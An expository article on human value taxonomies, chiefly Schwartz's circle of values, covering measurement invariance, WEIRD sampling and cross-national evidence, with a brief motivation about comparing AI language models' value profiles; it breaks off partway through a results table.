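# Universal taxonomies of human values, and whether they can measure AI

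## What would make a taxonomy of values universal?

Social psychologists define a value as a broad goal that people consider desirable and use as a standard for judging actions, policies and each other. Honesty, equality, obedience and pleasure are examples. In *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, the social psychologist Shalom Schwartz (2023) sums up several decades of theorising in six features. Values are beliefs bound up with feeling. They concern desirable goals, apply across situations (honesty matters at work as well as at home) and serve as criteria of good and bad. People rank them by importance, and these rankings, called value priorities, guide action because almost anything a person does serves some values and works against others. In Schwartz's example, going to church may express tradition, conformity, security and benevolence but work against pleasure,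 independence and excitement.

A moral norm is narrower than a value. It is a rule about a particular kind of conduct, such as returning what one borrows, that a community considers right and enforces with blame or punishment. One value, such as fairness, may underlie many norms. People can also value pleasure or success without thinking anyone is obliged to pursue them, so not every value is a moral one.

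A value taxonomy is a fixed list of values or moral categories that researchers use to sort answers, texts or actions. Four are especially well known. Schwartz arranges ten basic values, including power, achievement, benevolence and tradition, in a circle with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones opposite. Morality-as-cooperation, a theory associated with the anthropologist Oliver Scott Curry, describes morals as solutions to recurring problems of cooperation and lists seven kinds: helping kin, loyalty to one's group, returning favours, bravery, deference to superiors, fair division and respect for property. The anthropologist Richard Shweder divides moral discourse into three ethics: autonomy (harm and rights), community (duty and role) and divinity (purity and the sacred). Moral foundations theory, developed by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and colleagues, traces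 moral judgement to several innate bases, including care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity.

Interest in such lists has grown with AI language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. People in many countries ask the same few models personal and moral questions, and researchers want to compare the values in a model's answers with those of another model, another version of the same model, or a country's population. A taxonomy provides common categories for the comparison, and a model's scores on them form its value profile. Researchers obtain the scores by having the model fill in a questionnaire written for people, making it choose between conflicting goods, or classifying what it writes in ordinary conversations.

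The anthropologist Joseph Henrich, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, describes a 2023 comparison in which ChatGPT's answers to survey questions and psychological tasks were closest to those of people in the United States, New Zealand and Germany, and far from those of people in Africa and the Middle East. Such comparisons produce numbers whether or not the numbers mean the same thing for a model as for a person. *Position* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026) likens the practice to strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm. But the list of values must first fit human societies in general, because a list that fits only some of them can't be used to measure how close a model is to humanity as a whole.

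### Three claims in one word

A psychologist who calls a taxonomy universal may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one does little to support the others.

The most modest standard of universality is prevalence, the share of societies in which observers have recorded a given moral or value. In *Cultural Universals* (2025), Manvir Singh distinguishes absolute universals such as language and music, which all known populations have, from near-universals such as the ability to make fire, which most have. Statistical universals are traits that pass a threshold set in advance. An exception does not always disprove a claim about the mind. The Northern Aché of Paraguay seem to have lost lullabies after their population repeatedly collapsed, yet Singh still regards the psychology behind lullabies as apparently universal. Similarly, a people with few possessions might have few rules about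 theft and still resent a thief.

Tests of prevalence rely on the written record. Anthropologists have compiled standard lists of 186 and 60 societies, but Singh points out that lists short enough to work with leave out much of human diversity. He adds that the societies on them are not fully independent cases, since neighbours borrow from each other and related peoples share ancestors. Borrowing also makes it harder to explain why something is widespread. Domestic dogs live nearly everywhere because people passed them on, so their prevalence doesn't show that humans have an innate disposition to keep them.

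A stronger claim is that values have the same structure everywhere, meaning that the same values go together and the same values conflict. Two societies might both recognise obedience and independence, but in one, the people who care most about obedience care least about independence, while in the other the same people prize both. The two societies would share these categories but differ in structure. Personality research has found this kind of difference. The Big Five model, on which people differ mainly along five dimensions, holds up well in wealthy industrial populations, but among the Tsimane, who forage and farm in Bolivia, researchers found two dimensions instead.

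The most demanding claim is that people everywhere have the same value priorities. Singh's article also has a cautionary example for this claim, about the senses. An international team tested 20 languages and found no single order in how well people communicate about the different senses. Western writers since Aristotle had assumed that people everywhere communicate best about sight and hearing, then touch, taste and smell.

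A taxonomy can measure values even if the last of the three claims is false, since it can compare people with different priorities just as a ruler can compare people of different heights. Differences in structure are a problem because the values that are compatible or in conflict with "obedience" would then vary between countries, so the same score could mean different things. Missing categories are a worse problem.

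The cultural psychologists Ara Norenzayan and Steven Heine offered a finer grading in 2005. They treated psychological processes as tools and asked whether people everywhere have the same tool, use it for the same purpose, and use it equally readily. A tool that some societies lack is a nonuniversal. One that everyone has but that serves different purposes in different places is an existential universal. If the purpose is the same and only the readiness differs, it is a functional universal, and a tool that passes every test is an accessibility universal. For values, the existential level corresponds closely to prevalence, and the accessibility level to something like shared priorities. The functional level fits values less closely. Respect for elders might serve the same purpose in two societies, keeping families together, but clash with personal ambition in only one of them.

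### Measurement invariance

Claims about structure and priorities usually rest on questionnaires, so a difference between two countries' answers may come from how the questionnaire works rather than from people's values. Schwartz gives an example from research on the political scientist Ronald Inglehart's four-item survey, which sorts people into "materialists", who put economic and physical security first, and "postmaterialists". Replacing the item about fighting rising prices with one about creating more jobs substantially changed how many people counted as materialists. The jobs item produced more materialists when unemployment was high, and the prices item produced more when inflation was high. A comparison of two countries with different economies would therefore reflect economic conditions as well as values.

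Measurement invariance is evidence that a questionnaire measures the same thing in the same way in two groups. In the formal definition that Sühr and colleagues use, it holds when people with the same level of the underlying trait give the same distribution of answers, whichever group they belong to. The usual test starts from a simple model of how an answer comes about, which Cheung (2025), in *Measurement Invariance*, writes essentially as

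x = τ + λξ + δ

Here x is a person's answer to one item, say on a scale from 1 to 6, and ξ (xi) is how much the person cares about the value, which nobody can observe directly. The loading λ (lambda) is how many scale points the answer rises when ξ rises by one unit. The intercept τ (tau) is the expected answer from someone whose ξ is zero, and δ (delta) is noise. Researchers fit the model to both groups at once, then force more and more of its parameters to be equal across the groups, checking at each step whether the fit gets noticeably worse.

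The first step is to test configural invariance, which requires that the same items belong to the same values in both groups, though loadings and intercepts may differ. Passing this step shows that the questionnaire has the same broad structure in both groups, but it doesn't justify any numerical comparison between them.

Metric invariance adds the requirement that loadings be equal across countries. One more unit of caring about tradition then changes the answer to each item by the same amount in both countries, so researchers can compare how values covary with each other or with age and income. The intercepts τ do not affect these comparisons, because the covariance between two items that measure the same value is the product of their loadings and the variance of ξ.

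Scalar invariance also requires equal intercepts, and researchers can compare averages only if it holds. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Student Notebook*, scientists typically stop at the first step that fails and then check the items one by one to find the cause.

Two invented countries, Arvia and Belland, show why the last step matters. People in both care about tradition equally, with an average ξ of 3. Researchers measure it with three items, each with a loading of 0.8 and an intercept of 1, so the average answer to every item should be 1 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.4. But the Belland translation softens "follow the customs of one's elders" to something closer to "be polite about the customs of one's elders", which almost anyone can endorse. This raises that item's intercept in Belland to 1.9.

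| Average answer | Arvia | Belland |
|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Item 2 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Item 3 (mistranslated) | 3.4 | 4.3 |
| Tradition score | 3.4 | 3.7 |

Belland now looks more traditional than Arvia. If achievement scores 3.5 in both countries, the error also reverses a ranking, so that Bellanders appear to put tradition above achievement while Arvians appear to do the opposite. Because the loadings are equal, the questionnaire passes the metric test, and every correlation in the data is sound. The scalar test catches the mistake because the size of the gap differs from item to item. If Bellanders really cared more about tradition, with an average ξ of 3.5, all three items would have risen by 0.4.

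A test on the tradition items alone cannot distinguish a real difference in values from a habit that raises every answer equally. Suppose the translation is perfect, but Bellanders tend to agree with whatever statement they read, a habit known as agreement bias, and this adds 0.4 to every answer. All the items rise together, just as they would if Bellanders really valued tradition more. Researchers often deal with this by centring, which means subtracting each respondent's average rating across all the values, so that the scores show relative importance.

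Not everyone accepts that groups can be compared only if a scale shows scalar invariance. Welzel and colleagues argue in *Against the Mainstream* that failures of the invariance test arise arithmetically when groups have different averages on scales with fixed ends. If nearly everyone in a country gives a value 5 or 6 out of 6, answers vary little, so correlations shrink and the loadings differ from those in other countries, even though people understand the items as everyone else does. Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues reply in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research* that several of the critique's key arguments are conceptually and statistically wrong.

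The dispute is partly about what a value score is. On a reflective view, the underlying value produces the answers, so the items should correlate. On a formative view, which Meuleman and colleagues attribute to their opponents, the researcher builds an index from chosen components that need not correlate. *The mismeasure of culture* (2025) raises a different objection, tracing the invariance standard to concerns about fairness in high-stakes testing of individuals and arguing that it rarely suits comparisons between societies.

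The critics have a point about mechanical pass marks, since a test may fail because answers crowd one end of the scale. The formative defence is less helpful for a universal taxonomy. It lets researchers compare countries on an index, but without the claim that one shared value lies behind the answers everywhere, which is the claim in dispute.

### Whose answers

An invariance test covers only the groups that took part, and for most of psychology's history those groups have been few and similar. In *The weirdest people in the world?*, Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010) argued that behavioural scientists generalize about all humans from samples of Western, Educated, Industrialized, Rich and Democratic (WEIRD) societies. They reviewed comparative studies on subjects from visual perception to fairness and moral reasoning, and found that people in these societies were often outliers. In an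 encyclopedia entry, Henrich warns against dividing the world into WEIRD and non-WEIRD. He compares this to sorting animals into penguins and non-penguins, which would put cobras and robins in the same group.

The imbalance has persisted. In *To Whom National Culture Matters*, de Almeida, Uchida and colleagues (2026) cite a count of leading American journals from 2003 to 2007 in which 96% of samples were Western. In *WEIRD but Also Inconsistent*, Petrutiu, Birney and colleagues (2026) classed 67.6% of 1,293 samples in five British journals from 2021 to 2023 as Western, while 15 samples came from Africa. The two figures describe different journals, so they do not measure a trend. The true Western share in the British set may also be higher, since 13.1% of samples had no country reported. Readers often get little warning of the imbalance, because only about a quarter of the 78,105 social psychology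 articles that de Almeida and colleagues searched mention any country in the title or abstract.

Survey respondents are also seldom representative of their own country. Petrutiu and colleagues found that 18.9% of the samples consisted only of students and that 36.6% came from crowdsourcing platforms, where people complete surveys for pay. In the social psychology journal, the crowdsourced share was 59%. These online workers tend to be younger, better educated, more liberal and less religious than the populations around them. According to Schwartz, age and education help shape value priorities, so an online sample can give a wrong picture of what a country's people care about even when every survey item works perfectly.

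Cross-national studies of values have also relied heavily on schoolteachers, partly because teachers pass a society's values on to its children. The management scholar Geert Hofstede based his value profiles of 53 nations and regions on employees of one company, IBM. When groups are matched like this, schooling is unlikely to explain a difference between Japanese and Brazilian teachers. But teachers in two countries may resemble each other more than the two populations do, so a taxonomy that fits both groups of teachers could look more universal than it is.

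Wider sampling does not fix a list of values that was too narrow to begin with. *Psychology's WEIRD Problems* extends the critique from participants to theories, methods and institutions. This matters for taxonomies because respondents can only judge the values they are given. The psychologist Milton Rokeach's survey, which many later studies used, asked people to rank two sets of 18 values and was meant to cover the whole range. Schwartz observes that it left out tradition and power, so surveying more countries could not have shown how much those values mattered to respondents.

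## What is Schwartz's circle of values, and how well is it supported?

Rokeach collected his 36 values from the literature, interviews in Michigan and words for personality traits. Schwartz wanted a theoretical basis for his list. He treats values as goals, so one value differs from another in the goal it expresses. *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?* (Schwartz, 1994) derives these goals from three requirements of every society: to meet individuals' biological needs, to coordinate social interaction, and to ensure that groups survive and function smoothly.

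Conformity, for example, comes from the need for smooth interaction and group survival, which both require people to restrain impulses that would hurt others. Self-direction comes from the organism's need for mastery and from the need for some independence in dealing with others. The table lists all ten values in their order around the circle, with the narrower values that Schwartz and his colleagues divided them into in 2012.

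| Value | Central goal | Requirement behind it | Values in the 2012 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Organism, interaction | Thought; action |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty, challenge | Organism | Stimulation |
| Hedonism | Pleasure | Organism | Hedonism |
| Achievement | Success by social standards | Interaction, group | Achievement |
| Power | Status, control of people and resources | Interaction, group | Dominance; resources |
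| Security | Safety and stability of self, relationships and society | All three | Personal; societal |
| Conformity | Not upsetting others or breaking norms | Interaction, group | Rules; interpersonal |
| Tradition | Respect for inherited customs and religion | Group | Tradition |
| Benevolence | Welfare of people one is close to | All three | Caring; dependability |
| Universalism | Welfare of all people and of nature | Organism, group | Concern; nature; tolerance |

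The 2012 list also includes two values that sit on the borders between others, bringing the total to nineteen. Face (protecting one's public image) sits between power and security, and humility sits between conformity and benevolence.

The derivation makes the list plausible but doesn't prove it. For example, we can't tell from groups' need to survive whether tradition and conformity are two values or one. Schwartz also thinks universalism emerges when people deal with outsiders, recognise that groups depend on each other and notice that natural resources are scarce, so a small, isolated society without it would not contradict his theory.

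### Why a circle

Schwartz arranges values in a circle, with values that the same action can serve next to each other and values that conflict on opposite sides. Someone who defies authority, for example, acts on self-direction and often on stimulation, but against conformity. Achievement conflicts with benevolence because pursuing personal success tends to get in the way of helping others, and tradition conflicts with stimulation because keeping to inherited customs leaves less room for novelty.

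Neighbouring values on the circle share a motive. Power and achievement both concern social esteem, achievement and hedonism both centre on one's own satisfaction, and hedonism and stimulation both involve pleasant excitement. The circle closes with security and power, which both involve avoiding uncertainty by controlling relationships and resources. Tradition and conformity are so close that Schwartz gives them the same direction on the circle, with tradition further out. Schwartz's *Basic Human Values* describes conformity as deferring to people one meets, such as parents and bosses, and tradition as deferring to customs and ideas.

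Researchers often group the ten into four higher-order values. Openness to change (self-direction and stimulation) lies opposite conservation (security, conformity and tradition), and self-enhancement (power and achievement) lies opposite self-transcendence (universalism and benevolence). Hedonism belongs partly to openness and partly to self-enhancement. Researchers also divide the circle in half in two ways. Values with a personal focus, such as hedonism and power, concern outcomes for oneself, while those with a social focus, such as tradition and benevolence, concern outcomes for others or for institutions. Growth values, such as universalism and self-direction, motivate people most when they are free of anxiety, while self-protection values, such as security and power, are ways of coping with threat.

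The number of values in Schwartz's circle is a matter of convenience. *Toward a universal psychological structure of human values* (Schwartz and Bilsky, 1987) proposed eight, including one called maturity. By 1992 Schwartz had ten, and he wrote then that his division of the space was arbitrary because motives shade into each other like colours on a colour wheel. *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) moved to nineteen, partly because broad categories hid useful differences. In Italy, Spain and Germany, for example, people who cared about the security of society tended to think immigration had bad consequences, but caring about one's own safety did not predict that view. If the boundaries are arbitrary, evidence about the theory has to be mainly about the order of values around the circle, rather than whether there are exactly ten or nineteen.

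### From ratings to a map

Schwartz's first questionnaire, the Schwartz Value Survey (SVS), lists 56 or 57 abstract values, each with a short explanation. Respondents rate each one as a guiding principle in their life, from 0 (not important) to 7 (of supreme importance), or −1 for a value they oppose. The SVS worked less well with adolescents and people who had little schooling, so Schwartz developed the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ), which never mentions values. It describes a person and asks how similar that person is to the respondent, from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me). *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models* (Hanel, Litzellachner and Maio, 2018) gives an item for universalism–nature: "It is important to her to care for nature." The PVQ comes in several lengths. The 57-item version has three such sentences for each of the nineteen values.

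Researchers then usually centre the ratings by subtracting each respondent's average. Suppose one respondent gives tradition 6 and stimulation 4, with an average of 5 across all the values, while another gives them 4 and 2, with an average of 3. After centring, both score +1 on tradition and −1 on stimulation. They have the same priorities on these two values but use different parts of the scale.

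The next step is to correlate the values across respondents. Here are invented correlations between centred ratings of six values.

| | Stimulation | Achievement | Power | Tradition | Benevolence | Universalism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stimulation | 1 | 0.2 | −0.4 | −0.6 | −0.4 | 0.2 |
| Achievement | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | −0.4 | −0.6 | −0.4 |
| Power | −0.4 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | −0.4 | −0.6 |
| Tradition | −0.6 | −0.4 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | −0.4 |
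| Benevolence | −0.4 | −0.6 | −0.4 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Universalism | 0.2 | −0.4 | −0.6 | −0.4 | 0.2 | 1 |

Multidimensional scaling turns a table of correlations between values into a map. A computer gives each value a point and moves the points until values with higher correlations lie closer together. Achievement should be close to stimulation, power further away and tradition furthest. Those four points could lie along a straight line, but universalism has to be as close to stimulation as achievement is, and benevolence as close as power is, so the line has to bend until its ends meet.

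A regular hexagon fits this table exactly. If neighbours are 1 unit apart, values two steps apart are about 1.7 units apart and opposites are 2 units apart, so the distances match the order of the correlations. Real data never fit perfectly, and a number called Stress measures the misfit, with 0 meaning a perfect fit. Schwartz predicts the order of the values around the circle, but not equal gaps between them, so the circle is technically called a quasi-circumplex.

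### Tests across countries

*Universals in the content and structure of values* (Schwartz, 1992) reported evidence from 20 countries. A map averaged over 36 of the early samples put all ten values in separate regions and in the predicted order. But Schwartz had already revised the theory to fit the data, because tradition had appeared outside conformity, contrary to an earlier version.

Samples collected later are therefore a fairer test. By 1994 Schwartz had 97 samples from 44 countries, with 25,863 respondents, mostly schoolteachers and university students. He mapped the 56 SVS items separately for each sample and looked for a region for each of the ten values. He accepted a region if he had assigned at least 70% of its items to that value in advance. All ten values had their own regions in only 29% of samples, but in 84% each value had either its own region or one shared with a neighbour.

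The broad oppositions held up much better. Openness to change lay opposite conservation in 96 of the 97 samples, and self-enhancement lay opposite self-transcendence in 94. To test the finer order, Schwartz counted the swaps of neighbouring values needed to turn each observed circle into the predicted one. Ten samples needed none, and the median was 1.7. All but one sample matched the prediction significantly better than a random order would, but he concluded that the exact order of the ten values could not be called universal. His method was also somewhat lenient, since the judges drew the boundaries between regions by hand and knew which arrangement the theory predicted.

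Schwartz also looked for missing values. Local researchers added items to the survey in 19 of the samples, and nearly all of the added items grouped with the existing values. The exception was a group of four items about good citizenship, which formed a separate region for Polish teachers but not for Polish students. Spirituality, which Schwartz had thought might be an eleventh value, formed a region in only 42% of samples.

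Adding items to a survey built around ten values may not be the best way to find an eleventh. In *Do the PVQ and the IRVS scales for personal values*, Borg, Hermann and colleagues (2019) combined Schwartz's PVQ survey with a German scale that sociologists and criminologists had developed separately, using answers from 3,272 residents of Mannheim. Items from the German scale, such as having a clear conscience and inner harmony, suggested another basic value, peace of mind. Religion also fitted into the circle but had a component of its own. Data from one German city can't show that either is universal, but the result leaves open whether the ten values cover everything.

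### The nineteen values in 49 groups

*Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups* (Schwartz and Cieciuch, 2022) is the largest test of the refined theory. It pools data that researchers around the world collected between 2017 and 2020 from 53,472 people, using 32 language versions of the 57-item PVQ. Most were convenience samples, and coverage was uneven. The only African groups were from Ghana and South Africa, with 890 respondents between them, and both answered in English.

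Schwartz and Cieciuch first checked reliability, meaning how closely answers to the three items for a value agree. They used Cronbach's alpha, which usually runs from 0 to 1, and set a threshold of more than 0.60. Fifteen of the nineteen values met it in at least 41 of the 49 groups. Self-direction–thought met it in 35, achievement in 27, personal security in 16 and humility in only 4. Schwartz and Cieciuch suggest that humility may be hard to measure with similar items because it has two sources, concern for others and submission to social expectations. The four higher-order values were reliable in every group.

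Tests of measurement invariance gave mixed results. Configural and metric invariance held across all 49 groups for the values within self-transcendence, openness to change and conservation. The model for self-enhancement failed even the configural test. It passed after the researchers let two pairs of similar items, such as being wealthy and having the power that money brings, correlate beyond what the value they measure explains. It then came close to metric invariance. Such changes are common, but they weaken the evidence because the researchers made them after seeing the data.

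Scalar invariance failed everywhere by a wide margin. For self-transcendence, requiring equal intercepts lowered a fit index from 0.947 to 0.877, where 1 is a perfect fit and the largest acceptable drop was 0.01. Average scores therefore can't be compared across the 49 groups. Schwartz and Cieciuch maintain that metric invariance is enough to compare hierarchies, the order in which groups rank the values, but the example of Arvia and Belland showed that it isn't.

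These invariance tests covered each higher-order value separately, so they can't show whether opposing values conflict. To test this, Schwartz and Cieciuch drew a map from the centred ratings, weighting all groups equally, and the nineteen values appeared in exactly the predicted order. They then rotated each group's map to match the pooled one and measured the similarity, counting anything above 0.90 as a match. All 49 groups matched on the dimension that separates social focus from person focus, and 40 matched on the one that separates growth from self-protection. Ecuador, Ghana and the Philippines clearly did not match on the second dimension.

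About half the groups are European, so the pooled map against which the researchers judged the others is partly a European one. The results also depend on the questionnaire. The psychologist Ronald Fischer did a similar analysis of the ten values in 53 samples of teachers who had answered the SVS, and found an average similarity of 0.525, compared with 0.953 for the newer questionnaire. Schwartz and Cieciuch take this as a sign that their questionnaire is better, and they may well be right. It also means that the older survey supported the circle in individual countries less strongly than the 1994 counts of regions suggest. In *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave the 57-item version to 9,590 people in China and reported that it measured all nineteen values consistently.

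### One person's values

A circle based on correlations describes a population, whereas Schwartz's explanation is about trade-offs that each person faces. The circle could appear even if nobody felt any conflict between tradition and stimulation, for example if older people were taught to value tradition and younger people to value excitement.

Borg, Bardi and Schwartz (2017), in *Does the Value Circle Exist Within Persons or Only Across Persons?*, tested whether the circle holds within individuals. They used an unfolding model, which puts people and values on the same map. The closer a person's point is to a value, the more important that value is to the person. If the values form a circle, someone near benevolence should rate universalism fairly high and achievement low. The model doesn't assume a circle, so the values could have ended up in any arrangement.

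The five samples were 2,261 British residents chosen to represent the population, 151 adults in the United States, two groups of students in Britain (327 and 69) and 75 students in Iran. In every sample the values formed a clear circle, largely in the predicted order, and the map represented most individuals well. This is good evidence that many people's priorities follow the pattern, but weaker evidence that each person's values form their own circle, because everyone in a sample shares one map. Outside Britain and the United States, this evidence comes from only 75 students.

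### Does centring make the circle?

All five of these analyses used centred ratings, and centring itself creates some opposition between values. A person's centred scores add up to zero, so a high score on one value has to be offset by lower scores on others. With six values that vary equally, the average correlation has to be −0.2, as it is in the invented table. But if people answered at random, every pair would have a correlation of about −0.2, so centring alone can't explain why tradition conflicts with stimulation and not with conformity.

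Suppose the people in the invented table also differ in how highly they rate values overall, that these differences are unrelated to their priorities, and that they are as large as the differences on any single centred value. Without centring, the correlations would then be 0.6 between neighbours, 0.3 between values two steps apart and 0.2 between opposites. All are positive, but their order is the same, so the map is the same hexagon.

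Real ratings behave much like this. Borg and Bardi (2016), in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, reanalysed the five samples and added 54,673 adults from 29 European countries. Between 76% and 100% of the raw correlations among the ten values were positive in each sample, yet the maps still supported Schwartz's circle. Centring lowered Stress in all six samples when the points were forced onto a perfect circle, from 0.101 to 0.045 in the European one, but the raw ratings fitted slightly better in every sample when the points could go anywhere. So centring makes the map rounder, but the order of the values doesn't depend on it.

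The unfolding model depends more heavily on centring. With raw ratings from the 69 British students, a two-dimensional map showed no circle. The circle appeared only when a third dimension was added. The values then lay almost flat on a plane, and each person's distance from the plane reflected how highly that person rated everything. A circle found within persons is therefore a circle of relative priorities. Someone who prizes tradition may also rate novelty highly, though less highly than their other values.

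Schwartz argues for centring on the grounds that people use rating scales differently and that trade-offs between values are what guide behaviour. Borg and Bardi reply that a person's average rating may be informative, because people who rate all values highly may be more guided by values in general. In the European data, the average rating correlated at 0.24 with feeling positive about oneself and 0.22 with having a sense of direction in life. Agreement bias could produce the same pattern, since the item about feeling positive also asked people how far they agreed. Borg and Bardi leave the question open. Whether to centre matters less in studies of value structure than in studies that use scores to predict something else. For example, centring changed the correlation between tradition and self-rated health from −0.10 to −0.22.

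### A shorter scale

Much of the European evidence comes from a 21-item PVQ in the European Social Survey, a regular survey of attitudes across the continent. This version is too short to measure all ten values well. Cieciuch, Davidov and colleagues (2014) report in *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test* that earlier analyses could use it to separate only seven values and had to merge some neighbouring ones.

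A new 20-item version of the Human Values Scale has replaced the old one from the survey's 2025–26 round. Sommer, Dorer and colleagues (2025) explain in *Revision and Cross-cultural Adaptation of the Human Values Scale for Self-completion Modes* that respondents now fill in the questionnaire themselves, so the items are shorter and have a single gender-neutral wording. The old items often combined two statements, such as being humble and not drawing attention to oneself, and most of the new ones contain only one. In a pretest with 21 people in Germany, Ukrainian refugees asked whether to answer as they had been before the war or as they were now, so the researchers added "now" to the instructions.

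Scores on the new scale aren't directly comparable with the old ones, which breaks a series that began with the survey's first round in 2002. The scale can give scores for all nineteen values, but eighteen of them have only one item each, so researchers can't check whether items for the same value agree. Sommer and colleagues expected the relative importance of the values to stay largely stable, but had no data yet to test that or measurement invariance.

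## Why does the circle fit less well in poorer countries and outside student samples?

In South Africa and Uganda, answers to the SVS fit the circle much less well than answers elsewhere did. The survey's abstract wording may have been part of the reason. Schwartz simplified the wording of the PVQ until 11-year-olds in Uganda, Canada and Israel understood every item. Each item describes a person in two sentences, and he asked respondents how much that person was like them, rather than how much they were like that person. Thinking about themselves first would bring to mind many traits that the description leaves out, and they might then miss the similarity in values.

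*Extending the cross-cultural validity of the theory of basic human values* (Schwartz, Melech and colleagues, 2001) reported the first PVQ results, from representative samples of 3,210 people in South Africa and 5,867 in Italy, and from 840 Ugandan girls aged 13 and 14. In all three samples, the values formed a structure similar to the predicted one. This was an improvement, but according to Schwartz, a few of the ten values still did not separate clearly among Black South Africans and the Ugandan girls.

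Later figures suggest that wording was only part of the problem. *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) lists how often each questionnaire separated all ten values. The SVS did so in 30% of 49 samples, the 40-item PVQ in 44% of 97, and the 21-item PVQ in 79% of 71. The 21-item version is the shortest and least reliable, so better items are unlikely to explain its higher rate. But its samples came from the European Social Survey, and each had more than 1,000 respondents from a relatively developed country. Most of the other samples had 150 to 300 people and came from all over the world. Good items do seem to help, though, since the newer 57-item PVQ separated the ten values in 80% of 90 samples, most of which were also small.

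### A circle that narrows

Fontaine, Poortinga and colleagues (2008), in *Structural equivalence of the values domain across cultures*, tested whether small samples could explain the departures from the circle. They used SVS answers from one student sample and one teacher sample in each of 38 countries. The theory described the average of all the samples very well, and random error from small samples explained some of the departures from that average but not all of them. Students fitted better than teachers, and Western samples better than non-Western ones. The less developed a country was, the weaker the contrast between growth and self-protection values. As the contrast weakened, items from both sides moved towards the centre of the map, which squeezed the circle into an ellipse.

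Teachers and students are not typical of the general population, and the SVS is a demanding questionnaire. *The structural organization of human values* (Bilsky, Janik and Schwartz, 2011) avoided both problems by using the 21-item PVQ and 71 representative national samples from 32 countries in the European Social Survey, and it found the same pattern. Its method also favored the theory, because the computer started with every item at its predicted place on the circle and looked for a good solution from there, as Bilsky and Janik (2008) explain in an earlier working paper on the same data. Germany's three samples fitted perfectly. Departures from the circle that remain under this method are probably not artifacts of the mapping.

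Steinmetz, Isidor and Baeuerle (2012), in *Testing the Circular Structure of Human Values*, trusted maps less, citing evidence that multidimensional scaling is biased towards producing circles. They collected 318 tables of correlations among the ten values, from 88 studies with 251,239 respondents. They sorted the tables into eight clusters with similar correlations and fitted a mathematical model of a circle to each. The model fitted well in three clusters, which consisted largely of samples from German-speaking, Nordic, Latin European and English-speaking countries.

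Two clusters clearly did not fit the circle. In both, openness and self-enhancement values gathered on one side, and conservation and self-transcendence values on the other. One consisted almost entirely of European Social Survey samples, and 79% of its tables came from Eastern Europe. The other had no clear cultural profile but contained seven of the eight tables from sub-Saharan Africa.

Neither region nor student status alone explains how well the circle fits in this meta-analysis. Eastern European samples also made up 26% of a cluster that came close to the circle and contained no European Social Survey data. Student samples made up 70% of the cluster that matched the theory best, but also 65% of another where nearly all the values correlated positively and crowded into half the circle. Steinmetz and colleagues conclude that culture, questionnaire, survey method and age act together.

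### How much of the second dimension is left?

Bilsky, Janik and Schwartz described the circle as fitting "somewhat less well" in less developed societies. Strack and Dobewall (2012), in *The Value Structure in Socioeconomically Less Developed European Countries*, thought this understated the findings and set out to measure how much of the axis from growth to self-protection remained. They used 98 samples from 33 countries in the European Social Survey. For each sample, they divided the variance in the 21 answers (how much people differed) into parts due to agreement bias, the axis from social to person focus, and the growth axis.

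The growth axis accounted for 22% of the variance in Austria in 2002 but only 2% in Turkey in 2008. Its share correlated at 0.76 with an index of development that combined income, insecure employment, women's seats in parliament, broadband and research jobs. The social–person axis showed no such relation.

In nine samples, from Hungary, Romania, Slovakia, Turkey and Ukraine, the growth axis accounted for less than 5% of the variance. That is about what one of the 21 items would contribute, so by a common rule of thumb the axis is too weak to count as a dimension. The nine samples differed in other ways, though. Strack and Dobewall found that Slovakia in 2008 had the strongest social–person axis of all, at 29%, so its values did form something like a line. Turkey in the same year was weak on both axes, with the weakest social–person axis, at 10%, and the most agreement bias, at 32%.

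Because Strack and Dobewall fixed the direction of both axes from the pooled European data, if growth values correlate with each other differently in Ukraine, that difference would appear in their calculation as an absence of growth variance.

### From a circle to a line

A small model shows what happens to the correlations when the circle narrows. Suppose people differ in two unrelated ways: how far they lean towards social or personal goals, and how far they lean towards growth or self-protection. Each higher-order value combines one leaning of each sort. Self-transcendence is social and growth-oriented, conservation is social and self-protective, openness to change is personal and growth-oriented, and self-enhancement is personal and self-protective. Let S be the variance of the social–person leaning and G the variance of the growth leaning. Self-transcendence and openness, which share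 the growth side, then correlate at

r = (G − S) / (G + S)

The correlation between conservation and self-enhancement, the two self-protective values, is the same. The correlation between the two social values has the same size but the opposite sign, as does the correlation between the two personal values. Opposite values differ on both leanings, so their correlation is always −1.

| Correlation between | G equals S | G is a quarter of S | G is zero |
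|---|---|---|---|
| Self-transcendence and openness | 0 | −0.6 | −1 |
| Conservation and self-enhancement | 0 | −0.6 | −1 |
| Self-transcendence and conservation | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Openness and self-enhancement | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Either pair of opposites | −1 | −1 | −1 |

In the first column the four values lie at the corners of a square, which is as close to a circle as four points can get. In the last column they have merged into two points, one social and one personal, and people differ only in their position on the line between them. The correlations between opposite values are the same in every column. If national structures differ in this way, the correlations between neighbouring values should vary across countries while those between opposite values stay the same.

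Rudnev, Magun and Schwartz (2018) provide the best test in *Relations Among Higher Order Values Around the World*. They used 376 samples from 104 countries, with 466,047 respondents in total. The data came from six rounds of the European Social Survey, SVS answers from teachers and students, and two waves of the World Values Survey, which measures each of the ten values with a single item. They calculated the correlations among the four higher-order values within each sample, using centred ratings. They then averaged the results without weighting samples by their countries' populations, and tested whether national income per person predicted differences in the correlations.

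| Higher-order values | Position | Average correlation | In richer countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness and conservation | Opposites | −0.73 | Unchanged, allowing for schooling |
| Self-transcendence and self-enhancement | Opposites | −0.56 | Unchanged, allowing for schooling |
| Openness and self-transcendence | Neighbours, both growth | −0.41 | Less negative |
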